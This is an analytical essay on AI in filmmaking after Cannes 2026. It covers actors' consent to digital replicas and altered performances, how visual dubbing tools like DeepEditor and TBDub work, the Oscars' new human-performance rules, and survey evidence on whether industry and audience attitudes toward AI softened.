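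Gal Gadot could have her lawyers spend six months examining what AI might do to her performance in *Bitcoin*. An actor offered €250 for the use of his image in a French commercial had less room to negotiate. Both could give consent that was valid on paper, but if the actor in the commercial needs his fee to pay the rent, he may initial a clause that he would have struck out if he were better known.

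When a producer first hires an actor, the union generally forbids her to ask for his consent to use a digital replica of him in a different film. She has to wait until she has a particular use in mind, and by then he already has the first job and can refuse without losing it. The main exception is for a group of films planned together, such as a trilogy, and even then she must identify the films and describe how the replica will be used in each.

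Actors have less protection against alterations within the same film. The producer may put the consent clause in the employment contract, which the actor signs when most anxious to please. The clause must describe the alteration specifically, which limits what the producer can obtain this way, but a producer who already knows she wants to change a scene could describe the change and make agreement a condition of the part.

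A.R.T. is better on this point when the manager uses it to ask for consent. The husband receives the request after he has done his work, so the producer can no longer threaten to give the part to someone else, and he can see the altered shot instead of trying to imagine it from a clause. He may still worry about his next job, because the ledger records difficult actors as well as difficult producers, and people who might hire him again will see that he declined.

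The new agreement does little about pressure on actors during hiring. A producer who wants to scan an actor must now have an "articulable business reason", but doesn't automatically have to tell the actor what it is. The Human Consent Standard has the same weakness. Venable warns that companies could make work conditional on broad AI permissions, so that an actor would have to agree to "allowed with terms" to get a part.

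Collective bargaining is the most promising remedy because it can set some terms that an individual actor can't waive. An actor with no leverage still gets the minimum rate for a replica, and a producer can't use the actor's desperation to buy blanket consent to every future film. The 2026 agreement also protects the union's leverage during a strike, when a studio could otherwise keep filming with replicas of striking actors. Producers may not use a replica during a strike if they would need the actor's consent and the actor would be entitled to refuse to work.

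## Whether editing a performance differs from generating one

Much of the goodwill towards AI at Cannes rested on the idea that assistive tools, unlike generative ones, begin with a real actor. Flawless makes this distinction on its help page, reserving "generative" for software that synthesises faces, voices and performances "that did not previously exist". If the distinction holds, an actor can welcome DeepEditor and oppose video generators without contradicting herself. It works fairly well for performances but badly for pixels, and it provides little information about whose work trained the software or whose job the software replaces.

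### The case for a difference

The best argument for the distinction is that an editor has to work within an actor's performance, whereas someone typing a prompt into a video generator starts without one. According to Walden, DeepEditor changes only the area below the eyes, and the new movement comes from the same actor, either from another take or from a line he recorded later. His eyes, posture and gestures stay as he performed them. Rob Hall, the editor of *Fall* and now Flawless's chief of film innovation, predicts whether a new line will work by covering the mouth on the screen with his hand and watching the eyes and body. If he doesn't believe that the person could have said the line, he expects the edit to fail.

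Defenders can also say that the software improves on something editors already do. Hall has edited 15 films and says he changed about a hundred lines of dialogue in each. An editor usually hides a new line by cutting to the back of the actor's head or to someone else's reaction, but with DeepEditor the shot can stay on the actor's face.

The other two parts of the case concern training data and copyright. Mann told Walden that Flawless had done a lot of work to make sure "all the models are clean", presumably meaning that it had the rights to the material it trained them on. Flawless also promises never to train its models on customers' films, and it tells studios that they can copyright the results.

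Anyone watching an editor use DeepEditor can see that it starts from real footage, but the claim about training data depends on Mann's word. Copyright law doesn't neatly separate AI that edits performances from AI that generates them either, since a person who writes the script for a wholly generated film can own the copyright in that script.

### How visual dubbing works

Flawless's method is proprietary. The company calls the central process DeepCapture and describes it as a detailed scan of an actor's existing performance. The best published guide is *Deep Video Portraits* (Kim, Garrido and colleagues, 2018), which Mann found when he was looking for a better way to dub *Heist*. The paper explains its method in enough detail to follow a shot from beginning to end, though Flawless may now do things differently.

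The software first fits a 3D model of a face to every frame of the video. It describes each frame with 261 numbers, and for dubbing the researchers replace only the numbers for expression:

| What the numbers describe | How many | In a dubbed shot |
|---|---:|---|
| Identity (the shape of the face and the colour of the skin) | 160 | Unchanged |
| Expression | 64 | Replaced |
| Lighting | 27 | Unchanged |
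| Position and angle of the head | 6 | Unchanged |
| Direction of the eyes | 4 | Unchanged |

The shape of the face in any frame is a sum:

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{a} + \sum_{k=1}^{80} \alpha_k \mathbf{b}_k + \sum_{k=1}^{64} \delta_k \mathbf{c}_k$$

Here **v** is the position of every point on the face, and **a** is an average face. Each **b** is a way one person's face differs from another's, such as a wider jaw, and its *α* value sets how much of that difference this person has. Each **c** is a way a face can move, and its *δ* value sets how much of that movement he is making at that moment. Since identity and expression are separate sums, the researchers can change a face's expression without changing its identity.

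Next they film a dubbing actor saying the new line and fit the same model to her face. They copy the numbers that describe her expression to the actor in the film, measuring both faces from a neutral pose so that he doesn't take on her resting expression. In one test, a professional dubbing actor supplied an English translation for actors who had spoken German.

The computer then renders the altered face as a crude mask with no hair or background, and a neural network turns this into a realistic picture. The network learns from about a minute of footage of the actor, with each real frame paired with a crude rendering of it. It learns to reproduce the real frame, while a second network learns to tell the copies from the originals. For each new frame, the network also receives renderings of the previous ten, which keeps the movement smooth. The largest pictures in the study were 512 pixels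 square, with about an eighth as many pixels as a standard cinema frame, so Flawless still had a lot of work to do.

DeepEditor's interpolation control runs from 0, which keeps the original performance, to 100, which uses all of the new one. In the published model, an editor could get this effect by blending the two sets of expression numbers:

$$\delta = (1 - w)\,\delta_{\text{old}} + w\,\delta_{\text{new}}$$

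In this formula, *w* is the setting divided by 100. In the thriller, the editor changed the husband's "asleep" to "awake". His lips are closed at the end of the old word and slightly open at the end of the new one. For simplicity, suppose a single number controls his jaw, 0.2 for the old word and 0.8 for the new. At a setting of 25, the result is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.35, and the network draws one mouth that is slightly open. A cross-dissolve, the ordinary way of fading between two shots, would lay a faint open mouth over a closed one. Hall makes the same contrast when he explains the control, calling it "a change in the facial expression".

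### The new mouth is generated

Software generated the husband's slightly open mouth, which no camera recorded. Kim and colleagues describe the core of their system as "a generative neural network", and that network redraws the whole frame, including the hair and the background. If "generative" refers to how software makes pictures, visual dubbing is generative AI.

Flawless can reply that it uses the word for software that invents a performance, not for all software that computes pixels. That is reasonable, because nearly every modern film contains pixels that a computer has altered. A better test is how far the real footage determines the result. The published method leaves 197 of the 261 numbers unchanged, but that count slightly understates the change, because the other 64 cover most of what a face does when it speaks.

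The editor can also depart from what the actor did by using DeepEditor's second control, Scale, which makes a delivery bigger, more like shouting, or smaller, more like a whisper. If the editor changes the husband's word and then turns up the scale, the audience will see a performance the actor never gave, although Flawless writes that "no new performance is invented". Editors have always assembled such performances from pieces of different takes. DeepEditor lets them use much smaller pieces and leaves no cutaway to make an attentive viewer suspicious.

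The 2018 method supports one part of the defenders' case, because it didn't need a library of other people's films. The researchers trained the image-generating network from scratch on footage of the actor himself and used 200 scans to model how faces differ. Flawless may do something similar, since Walden writes that DeepCapture learns an actor's "intricacies and nuances". If so, Flawless's promise not to train on customers' films presumably applies only to models that it uses for more than one customer.

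Some newer systems leave more to the software. *TBDub* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual dubbing system that a team at the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba released in September, partly for livestreams. It builds on a video diffusion model, which, like many video generators, makes moving pictures by gradually removing noise. The system takes the original video and a new soundtrack and works out the mouth movements from the sound, without anyone filming a dubbing actor's face. The researchers note that no single set of frames is correct for a new soundtrack, so the model partly determines how the person speaks.

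Earlier systems commonly redrew a marked area of the lower face. X-Dub, the system the Alibaba team started from, doesn't confine its changes to a marked area, which helps it cope with turned heads or a hand in front of the mouth. But this also means the model can alter things nobody asked it to. Li and colleagues list skin texture, face shape, eyes, hair and lighting, and they also describe teeth that blur, flicker or fuse together. They warn that a frame can look plausible and still be unsuitable as an edit of a particular person.

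TBDub reduces the problem, partly by giving the model a clear picture of the speaker's teeth. When people rated the results, it scored 0.95 points higher than X-Dub for preserving identity, but only 0.14 points higher for matching the lips to the sound. These failures give an actor who receives an altered shot a reason to check more than his lips before approving it, though they aren't evidence against DeepEditor, which Hall says does not alter the eyes.

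Alibaba's team has also put the code and trained models online. Anyone can download them and change what an actor appears to say in real footage, which is the kind of edit Flawless calls assistive. Nothing equivalent to A.R.T. prompts them to ask the actor. Whether "assistive AI" is ethical depends much more on the people who use it and the rules they follow than on the technique.

### Other companies' tools

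On the same help page, Flawless promises that "no third-party models are used in final pixel", meaning that no other company's AI draws any part of the finished picture. Yet the platform it announced in May is supposed to include other companies' tools. Both statements can be true if those tools aren't used to make the picture. Respeecher, for example, works with voices. The promise may also cover only DeepEditor, the product the help page describes. But if Google DeepMind's video generator supplied shots for a finished film, Flawless could no longer make the promise for the whole platform.

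A promise about pixels also doesn't cover an actor's voice. If the producer couldn't find the word "awake" in another scene and had voice software create it, the husband's real face would move in time to a word he never spoke. Flawless's definition of generative AI includes synthetic voices, so its platform could be partly generative even if it never used another company's video model. Flawless could clear this up by publishing whether each tool makes pictures or sound and what its developer trained it on.

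### *Hell Grind* and a rooftop fight

*Hell Grind*, Higgsfield's action fantasy, should be an easy case of a generated performance, though accounts of its Cannes screening conflict. A festival spokesperson told Landymore, in *Cannes Film Festival Says the Wall Street Journal Is Wrong*, that third parties had organised the event. Higgsfield then said it had shown the film at the market, and Patton (2026) also places the screening there in *Higgsfield Academy Teaches How to Make AI Movies for Free*. Tubefilter reports in *At Cannes, ByteDance brings generative AI films into the market* that the film screened at an AI film festival next to Cannes.

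JoBlo's editor-in-chief attended the screening and wrote about it in *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (Chris, 2026). He says it was an invitation-only market screening, and that companies book such screenings themselves. His description largely reconciles the festival's account with Higgsfield's.

The directors wrote prompts, often about 3,000 words long, that each produced about 15 seconds of video. Creative Bloq reports that they generated 16,181 clips to get the 253 shots in the first 25 minutes, or about 64 attempts per shot. Higgsfield put the cost at about $500,000, including $400,000 for computing. The directors clearly exercised a lot of judgement, but they weren't choosing between takes of an actor's performance, as they would on a normal set.

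The film still drew on real people. Barlow (2026) saw it in London in June and reports in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks* that, according to Higgsfield's chief executive, the team modelled the hero on an employee. The other characters looked to Barlow like blends of famous actors, and one looked "a little too much like Naomi Watts". The employee presumably agreed to appear, but the actors would have had no such choice if the model learned their faces from films.

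Both reviewers found the characters unconvincing. Chris noticed their eyes, and Barlow thought the fights worked better than the conversations. This is a practical reason to start with a real actor, but it may not hold for long. Barlow recalled that the films at an AI festival he attended a year earlier ran for about five minutes.

A viral video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop is harder to classify. Many people thought it was entirely generated, but Landymore reports that AI had changed the appearance of two human performers filmed in front of a green screen. The video therefore used a real performance, which is the main qualification for assistive AI. But viewers could no longer see what the performers looked like, and if nobody asked Cruise and Pitt for permission, the video did what actors fear from generative AI.

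### Four questions instead of one

"Assistive" and "generative" each combine several facts that don't always go together. It is more useful to ask separately whose performance is on the screen, whose data trained the software, whose permission the filmmakers needed, and whose job the software might replace. The answers for five films discussed at Cannes are quite different:

| Film and use of AI | Whose performance? | Whose data? | Whose permission? | Whose job? |
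|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Watch the Skies*, a translated film | The original cast, with new mouth movements | Flawless's "clean" models, by its account | The cast | Few obvious losses if people record the English voices |
| *Fall*, with changed lines | The original cast, who recorded the new words | The same | The cast | Crew for a reshoot |
| *Bitcoin*, with real actors in generated places | The cast, unaltered according to the producers | Unclear | The cast, if AI alters them | Set builders and location crews |
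| The Lennon documentary, with generated images | Nobody's in the images of roses and light | Unclear | No performer for those images | Animators |
| *Hell Grind*, generated throughout | Nobody's | Unclear | The employee, and anyone a character closely resembles | Most of a cast and crew |

The two labels describe *Bitcoin* worst. Most of what the audience sees around the actors comes from AI, so the film looks generative, but if the producers are right, its actors' faces are less altered than those in *Fall*. An actor might reasonably prefer *Bitcoin* for that reason, while a carpenter might prefer *Fall*. Chris, who disliked *Hell Grind*, thought Liman's use of real actors, writers and craftspeople put *Bitcoin* in a different class.

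The answers about data are the vaguest because they depend on what technology companies choose to disclose. They also matter most to Mann's argument, but a video generator trained on licensed data, as he demands, could still put a whole crew out of work.

The answers about jobs show that assistive tools can reduce employment. Mann told Walden that a director who already has a good performance in one shot may need only one take from the next angle. He presented this as a relief from repetition, which it probably is for the actors. It also shortens the shoot, so camera assistants have fewer days of work.

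### The Academy's rule

The new Oscar rule on acting requires a human performance given with consent, and uses neither label. The 1 May announcement by the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), also requires screenplays to be "human-authored". The Academy can ask filmmakers for more information about how they used generative AI and how much of the authorship was human.

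A year earlier, the Academy had only told voters to consider how far a human was "at the heart of the creative authorship". Rottenberg notes in *Oscars tighten AI rules, emphasizing human authorship* that the Academy had not required filmmakers to disclose their use of AI. The new acting rule covers two of the four questions, performance and permission, but not training data or jobs.

The Oscars rule settles the extreme cases. An AI-generated character can't win an acting Oscar. The Independent's *Oscars cracking down on AI in latest awards update* (2026) gives the example of the late Val Kilmer, who is recreated with AI in a forthcoming film by Coerte Voorhees. Gal Gadot should be eligible for *Bitcoin* if the producers haven't altered her performance.

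The announcement doesn't specify how much of a performance an editor may alter before it stops being the actor's. The Academy's rules for the previous Oscars set clear limits on other matters, disqualifying a performance if another actor had dubbed all the dialogue and requiring animation in at least 75% of an animated feature (Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, 2025). If the dubbing rule still applies, an actor whose every line comes from someone else will be ineligible even when her lips match perfectly. But if she recorded every word herself, and an editor reshaped her mouth in 40 lines and turned up the scale in her big scene, she still performed the role, and voters might be rewarding the editor's adjustments without knowing about them.

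The word "consent" is also open to interpretation. The husband in the thriller agreed to play his part but declined the altered line, and the production overrode him. It is unclear from the announcement whether consent to the performance he gave on set would be enough, or whether he would also have to consent to the altered one.

It also doesn't bar wholly generated films from the other awards. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* may be an early test. gen-ai.news' *AI Movie ‘Gods Don’t Give Gifts’ Gets Serious with AI-Generated Grimes Cameo* (2026) reported in November that the film's campaign included Oscar-qualifying screenings. The AI-generated cameo by the musician Grimes presumably can't win an acting award, but a script by a human writer could be eligible. The animation award is a harder question, because the previous year's rules defined animation as movement that filmmakers create "by any human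 means". If that definition still applies, the Academy will have to decide whether writing a 3,000-word prompt counts as creating movement by human means.

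## Whether attitudes softened, and among whom

The reports from Cannes are evidence that people who make and sell films had become more willing to talk about using AI for routine work. They are much weaker evidence that many people had changed their minds. Performers were still demanding protection, and audiences were still wary of AI actors and scripts.

### Who the reporters spoke to

TheWrap's story about curiosity winning over fear gives the views of nine people, five of whom had a stake in AI. Scott Mann, Alan Pao and Jon Erwin have all developed AI tools, and Darren Aronofsky has an AI studio. The fifth, Todd Terrazas, co-founded AI on the Lot, an annual conference that had grown from 600 attendees to 1,200 and expected 2,000 in June. Of the other four, Demi Moore and Peter Jackson accepted AI, while Guillermo del Toro and Seth Rogen objected to it.

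The story quotes no buyer, sales agent or financier. It mentions a steady stream of curious buyers going to hear about *Bitcoin*, but curiosity about a $70 million film is part of a buyer's job. Erwin's surprise that other producers weren't already using the technology counts against the headline.

The Associated Press report in Newsday, which found the tone softening "in many quarters", drew on a better mix of people, including filmmakers, the festival's director and Kent Sanderson, chief executive of the American distributor Bleecker Street. Sanderson told a panel that AI would lower production costs and would be "a part of our business". Unlike Mann, he doesn't sell AI tools, so his view is better evidence of opinion in the trade. But the first person the report cited for the softer tone was Mann, who called the moment "a turning point", and the report ended with him outside his company's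 beach party.

Two news organisations therefore described a similar change partly on the word of the same executive. Mann told TheWrap that "everyone is using it", a common sales claim. He may well be right about the change, but he benefits if people believe him, because nervous producers have less reason to hold back if they think everyone else has accepted AI.

The settings also affected which views reporters heard. An AI company ran the yacht gathering where TheWrap met Erwin, and the roughly 100 guests had come to hear AI strategies. Neither report concealed who the hosts were. But interviewing 20 sales agents in their offices would have revealed more about what sales agents thought of AI than talking to 100 people who had accepted an invitation to that yacht.

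Hardly anyone in either story said they had changed their mind. Jackson had been using new technology in his films for decades, and Aronofsky already had his AI studio. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the actors' union negotiator, is a better example of a change of mind, because he said he had started out sceptical of Flawless. But that change concerned only one company, and he remained one of the industry's toughest negotiators on AI.

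A year earlier, the BBC's *AI was enemy No. 1 during Hollywood strikes* had already described executives, actors and filmmakers marvelling at AI-generated video over cocktails on an old Hollywood soundstage. If attitudes were softening, the change began before Cannes 2026, and journalists may have been reporting the same gradual shift each spring.

### What Follows counted

Stephen Follows, who analyses film industry data, tried to measure the attention paid to AI by tracking how often the trade press mentioned various new technologies from 2019 to 2026. He used the daily editions that Screen Daily, The Hollywood Reporter and Variety publish for attendees during the market. He concluded that AI had received more coverage, and for longer, than earlier fashions such as NFTs, the digital collectibles that briefly excited the film business.

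The number of mentions shows how often journalists wrote about a subject, but it doesn't measure whether anyone liked it. An article on Flawless's new platform and an article on 4,000 French actors denouncing AI would each add to the count. The totals for 2025 and 2026 could have been identical even if coverage had changed entirely from warnings to recommendations.

The count can also miss a technology that people have accepted. Follows points out that many start-ups at Cannes run on blockchain, the record-keeping system behind bitcoin, but have learned to avoid the word and talk about the benefits instead. If AI becomes an ordinary part of editing software, mentions of it may fall for the same reason.

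Follows (2026), in *What does the Marché du Film 2026 programme say*, also went through three years of the market's conference schedules and counted the sessions that mentioned AI. His totals give these shares:

| Year | Conference sessions | Sessions mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | 260 | 27 | 10% |
| 2025 | 239 | 21 | 9% |
| 2026 | 243 | 31 | 13% |

The rise in AI sessions looks steep compared with 2025 but modest compared with 2024, when there were only four fewer than in 2026. Follows attributes the 2025 dip to fatigue after the excitement over ChatGPT. The session titles changed more than the number of sessions did. In 2024 the sessions were about what AI meant for filmmakers, while in 2026 they covered practical matters such as how to license a synthetic voice.

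Conference organisers choose these sessions, so the schedule may not reflect what the audience wants. Roxborough wrote that Guillaume Esmiol, who came to the market from technology and start-ups, had been quietly remaking it in his own image. The number of panels grew from 95 in 2024 to 116 in 2026, and Follows suspects this is partly because sponsors will pay to put their chief executives on them.

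By his account, most of the companies on stage were start-ups selling AI tools to the film business. He wrote that OpenAI had no speaker, but he was working from the schedule as it stood ten days beforehand, and AIography's list for the invitation-only AI for Talent Summit included Chad Nelson of OpenAI.

A year earlier, many AI panels at the market struck a cautionary tone, according to *Eight takeaways from the 2025 Cannes Marché du Film* (Follows, 2025). Speakers raised copyright, labour rights and creative control, and some warned against using AI to imitate well-known directors. Microsoft, a key sponsor of the AI pavilion in 2024, did not return in 2025.

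In 2026 he remembered 2025 as a year when AI was everywhere and nobody knew what to do with it. Both descriptions, of worry and of confusion, could be accurate. If people were worried in 2025, the practical panels a year later suggest that some of the worry had faded, but if they were mainly confused, the panels may only show that they had learned how the tools worked.

*Risk mitigation and casual nihilism were the main themes* (Follows, 2026) suggests that people can adopt AI without warming to it. Reporting from the European Film Market in Berlin, three months before Cannes, Follows describes AI as fully embedded in the market "but not in people's hearts". Several filmmakers told him they were now expected to bring AI-generated videos to pitch meetings. He also cites a survey of 254 professional screenwriters in India, half of whom said producers wanted scripts faster because they assumed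 writers would use AI. Statistics on AI use will include writers who use it only because of that pressure.

### The "other Cannes"

Richard Lorber, who runs the American distributor Kino Lorber, spoke of an "other Cannes" of conversations about AI and the creator economy (people who make their living from online video). Writing in *Deal Scene* on Monday 18 May, as buyers were leaving, Ravindran reported that these conversations had brought a new wave of talent and executives to the seafront, while the festival and the film market were muted.

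Her account fits Screen Daily's finding that the technology sector moved in when the traditional film traders left. The mood of a place can change when its population does, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 30 of 100 people on the seafront like AI in the first week. Then 40 people leave, including 12 who like AI, and 40 technology workers arrive, 38 of whom like it. Now 56 of the 100 like AI.

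The figures are invented, and a reporter who knew the film trade would notice many of the newcomers. The turnover also can't explain everything, because Follows talked to buyers, sellers and financiers throughout the first week and still found them more comfortable discussing AI than the year before. But TheWrap's yacht party took place on Friday 15 May and Aronofsky's talk the next morning, just as one crowd was replacing the other. Screen Daily wondered whether the film and technology sectors could combine at future markets, which suggests they hadn't at this one.

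### What people could say, and where

A producer in a hotel suite and an actor at a press conference have different incentives when they talk about AI. The producer of the $10 million thriller is asking an investor for $3 million, so she wants to seem thrifty and up to date. Telling him that AI will shorten the shoot may help her even if she hasn't worked out how. An actor who praises AI on camera gains little and may annoy colleagues and fans, as happened to Gal Gadot. Del Toro could attack AI in front of film lovers at almost no risk.

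People at the market therefore had reason to exaggerate their enthusiasm for AI, while people on the public stage had reason to exaggerate their hostility. These incentives may explain some of the apparent gap between the two groups. A reporter who moved from press conferences to trade parties would hear a softer tone even if nobody had changed their mind.

Dealmakers and stars were also closer in their views on AI than a split between enthusiasm and anger would suggest. Moore, Jackson, Aronofsky and the director James Gray all accepted AI in some form. Follows found that even at the market, where acceptance was supposed to be highest, it was still impolite to describe AI as the creator of a film. Gray called AI a helpful tool that would not come close to the soul, a view that would have been acceptable at almost any sales meeting.

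Dealmakers may be more willing to consider AI as author in private than to mention it at a Cannes cocktail party, at least when the audience is large. Follows cites a Hollywood Reporter story about Zack London, who makes short satirical AI films under the name Gossip Goblin, working from a flat in Stockholm with a team of eight. His films have had more than 500 million views, and agents, producers and studios from Los Angeles have been flying to Sweden to meet him.

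Both groups also stood to lose from AI in ways they rarely admitted. Sales agents rely largely on actors' names to sell films, and if audiences accepted generated performers, anyone could offer buyers a cast. Sanderson told his panel that within a couple of years people would probably be able to make something resembling a Marvel film in their basements. Distributors would then face far more competition.

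Rushfield (2026) revealed in *First Look* that the producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin of the American Film Institute had organised off-the-record meetings about AI between film people and technologists. The first took place in November 2023, just after the strikes, in the Los Angeles studio of the digital artist Refik Anadol. Oscar-winning filmmakers, well-known actors, studio executives and major figures from Silicon Valley attended.

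In August 2026 the group issued its first public statement from a larger gathering of 120 people, arguing that Hollywood should stop treating all AI as the same thing. The group coined the phrase "Human Generative Workflows" for uses in which people keep detailed control over what generative software makes. Unlike the "assistive" label, this one implies that a tool can be generative and still serve a filmmaker.

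These meetings suggest that people in film, including actors and directors, were curious about AI well before Cannes 2026, and that at the festival they were partly saying openly what they had said in private for years. The people who came were probably more open to AI than most, since anyone who wanted nothing to do with it was unlikely to spend a weekend discussing it. Rushfield took part himself, so he has some interest in presenting the talks as important.

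### Use that nobody mentioned

Mann told TheWrap that many people were reluctant to admit they used AI. This claim is convenient for a vendor, because he can count both admissions and silence as evidence for it. But at least one film in the festival's main competition partly supports his claim.

*The Unknown*, directed by Arthur Harari, is about a photographer who wakes up in the body of a woman he has slept with, played by Léa Seydoux. On 22 November 2026, six months after the premiere, an audience member at the Marrakech film festival asked Harari about AI. He replied that he had never used it and saw no place for it in his work. Moments later he said that in one scene Seydoux kisses Seydoux, "and we had to use a deepfake tool to do that". He added that a person had programmed and controlled the tool, according to Inquisitr's *Arthur Harari explains deepfake use in Léa Seydoux scene* (2026).

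Harari doesn't seem to have been hiding anything. The scene is obviously a trick, he described it without being pressed, and the festival's regulations didn't require him to declare it. He seems to have thought the question was about writing, since he went on to call AI in screenwriting a slippery slope. But a researcher who asked him whether he used AI and recorded only his first answer would have counted him as someone who had never used it, even though his film contains a deepfake.

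Steven Soderbergh's Lennon documentary had already disproved TheWrap's statement that AI was not yet visible in any festival film. Harari's *The Unknown*, which used a deepfake tool, is a counterexample from the main competition, if such tools count as AI, as they ordinarily do. TheWrap could hardly have known about this in May. Its statement is also partly defensible because it said "visible", and this kind of visual effect is meant to go unnoticed.

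The festival may have shown such work before. In 2025, Deadline reported that the market's technology programme would include a case study of the Face Creative Engine, a tool from the French effects company McGuff. Julia Ducournau had used it in *Alpha*, which competed for the Palme d'Or that year. Critics at the premiere may never have heard of the tool, although anyone at the session could learn how the faces had been made.

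Other evidence suggests that the practice is widespread, which two or three films can't show. In May 2024, two years before the supposed turning point, HarrisX (2024) surveyed 150 decision makers at American media and entertainment companies for Variety. Of these, 79% said their companies were exploring, testing or using generative AI, 49% said they had introduced it in at least a few areas, and only 6% said they had banned it. *Most mainstream films already use AI* (Binns and Thomas, 2026) made a similar point about finished films during the festival. In July 2026 Netflix said it had used AI on about 300 titles that year, according to The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era*.

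The figures cover very different things. "Exploring" could mean that an executive had watched a demonstration, and Netflix's 300 titles might include one in which software removed a microphone from a single shot. Even so, they make it likely that many companies had adopted some form of AI before their employees felt able to say so in public. Some of the change that reporters noticed at Cannes may therefore have been people speaking more openly about AI, rather than softer attitudes to it. This openness is still useful to actors, who can't bargain over AI use that their employers won't admit to.

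### What film workers said in surveys

No survey seems to have asked the same film workers about AI before and after Cannes. The closest thing to a large poll of performers was a ballot by the British actors' union Equity, which announced the result on 18 December 2025, five months before Cannes. Of the film and television performers who voted, 99% were willing to refuse digital scanning on set to win protections against AI, according to The Canary's *Equity film and TV performers demand AI protections in 99% vote* (2025).

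The ballot was indicative: it tested opinion but didn't authorise a strike. Screen Daily reported that Equity wanted to require producers and others to get performers' informed consent before using their data to train AI. Pact, which represents British producers, replied that it was hard to agree such protections when the future was so uncertain. Equity said it would hold a second ballot, this time for industrial action, if Pact still refused.

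Union ballots on union demands usually produce large majorities, so the 99% shouldn't be taken as the share of actors who hate AI. Moore could have voted yes without contradicting anything she said at Cannes. But the vote does show that the relaxed mood there didn't extend to letting producers scan actors on whatever terms they liked.

Surveys of creative workers in general have found more ambivalence. A survey published in June by Adobe (2026), which sells AI tools to designers and video editors, put 41% of creatives in a "pragmatic middle" that was open to AI but not convinced. Within this group, only 25% used AI every day, but 86% said it had been good for their work overall. Adobe has a commercial interest in that finding, and brochure designers may feel differently about AI from performers whose faces are being scanned.

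A much smaller study without that commercial interest found a similar spread of attitudes. For Massey University's *Generative AI in the creative sector*, researchers interviewed ten creative workers in New Zealand in late 2025, including people in screen production and film sound. One had resisted AI "on every level", while others used it enthusiastically every day. Ten people are too few to show how common each view is, but the range is a reason not to treat "creatives" as if they shared one attitude.

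### What audiences said

Audiences have, on the whole, been less receptive to AI than the people at Cannes. This matters to everyone at the market because distributors are trying to guess what people will pay to watch.

A month before the festival, the entertainment data company Luminate published *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026). Luminate's *AI & Media* (2026), published in July, found that people were more wary of AI-assisted entertainment than interested in it, although some were ambivalent. They were most uncomfortable when AI generated something entirely or replaced a human performance. An article from Duke University describes a YouGov poll with much the same pattern, in which people were far less willing to accept AI that created new characters and footage or replaced actors.

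An earlier survey by the research firm NRG, which TheWrap jointly commissioned, specifically covered AI actors. In it, 56% of people thought AI actors would never be as good as human ones, while 7% thought they already were. The question was about quality, so the 56% would not include people who dreaded AI actors but expected them to become as good as human ones.

These results roughly match the distinction Follows found at the market, where people accepted AI as an analyst but not as an author. So a sales agent who would rather not describe a film as AI-made may have no artistic objection, and may simply understand what customers want.

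Growing use of AI at home doesn't seem to show whether attitudes have softened. In November 2025, Hub Entertainment Research (2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans aged 16 to 74 who had broadband. Three quarters said they had used generative AI, compared with a little more than half the year before. This is one of the few figures here that compare two years, but it measures only use, and a teenager who asks a chatbot for help with homework may still refuse to watch an AI film.

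Many young people apparently feel this way. Cheng (2026), in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*, describes a 22-year-old from Nashville who watched Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* in August. He noticed something odd about an animated segment, guessed that it was generative AI, and found it "really off-putting". Roth confirmed that some scenes contained AI elements, and people on social media attacked him for it.

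*Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*, an article on the Russian film site Фильм Про, relays figures that NRG collected on this age group for Cheng's article. Nearly two-thirds of the Generation Z respondents said it was unacceptable to create main characters with AI, while 39% expressed some interest. Respondents were also very suspicious of AI in posters and trailers. This should worry the people at Cannes who readily said they used AI for marketing, because young people are the audience that those at the market most want to attract. However, Luminate found that opinions on AI-assisted entertainment were most divided among young people.

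### The mood after Cannes

The first test of attitudes outside the market came within two weeks, when Martin Scorsese announced that he wanted to use AI for storyboards. The news had provoked an outcry by 5 June, according to franceinfo's *Intelligence artificielle dans le cinéma* (2026). Duke University adds that he had also backed the start-up whose image generator he used. People at the market had discussed using AI for storyboards quite comfortably, but outside it even a director as widely admired as Scorsese met with protest when he proposed it.

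Snow (2026), in *Hollywood's AI war cools off*, described a shift in Hollywood in June from resistance to cautious adoption. A month later, AFP's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reported that studios were using AI more openly while insisting that the creative process would stay untouched. In one example of this assurance, The Economist quoted Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, as saying that "it takes great artists to make something great".

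Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks, went further in the autumn and announced a studio devoted to AI films and television. He said that AI output had been "slop" until a couple of months earlier. TechRadar's *Hollywood is betting big on AI movies* set his announcement beside signs that audiences were growing more suspicious. Katzenberg says he changed his mind because the software improved. If other executives think as he does, their attitudes could keep softening as the tools get better, while actors who fear for their jobs would become more opposed.

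Governments were less relaxed. At a film summit in France in September, France and South Korea warned of AI's risks to creativity before more than 200 guests, including top executives from Sony Pictures and Disney, according to AFP's *France, SKorea warn at film summit of AI risks to creativity* (2026). In November, amid criticism of the apparent use of generative AI in his new film, David Fincher said he was "not a Luddite", Inquisitr reported. Paul Schrader, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, was meanwhile working with the AI studio Fable on hallucinations for his next film.

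Adoption of AI and public anger about it both continued after May. Each may have reinforced the other, since audiences can object to AI in a film only once they learn it was used.

In June, Fortune reported that business leaders at Cannes Lions were stressing the importance of human creativity and authenticity. Cannes Lions is a separate advertising festival, held in the same town a month after the film market. Its guests are mostly marketers, so their views don't show whether film producers changed their minds in May.

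### How to measure a change properly

The market could find out whether attitudes are changing, because it has the contact details of about 16,000 registered participants and knows which of them are buyers. It could send a short questionnaire to a random sample in April 2027 and to the same people the following year. Surveying the same people would separate changes in opinion from changes in who attends, so a technology worker who arrived in 2028 couldn't be mistaken for a sales agent who had become more favourable to AI. Asking people now how they felt in May 2025 would be much less reliable.

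The sample would have to be fairly large. If the market instead drew a fresh sample of 400 people each year, and about half approved of AI, the margin of error on the change would be:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{400}} \approx 0.07$$

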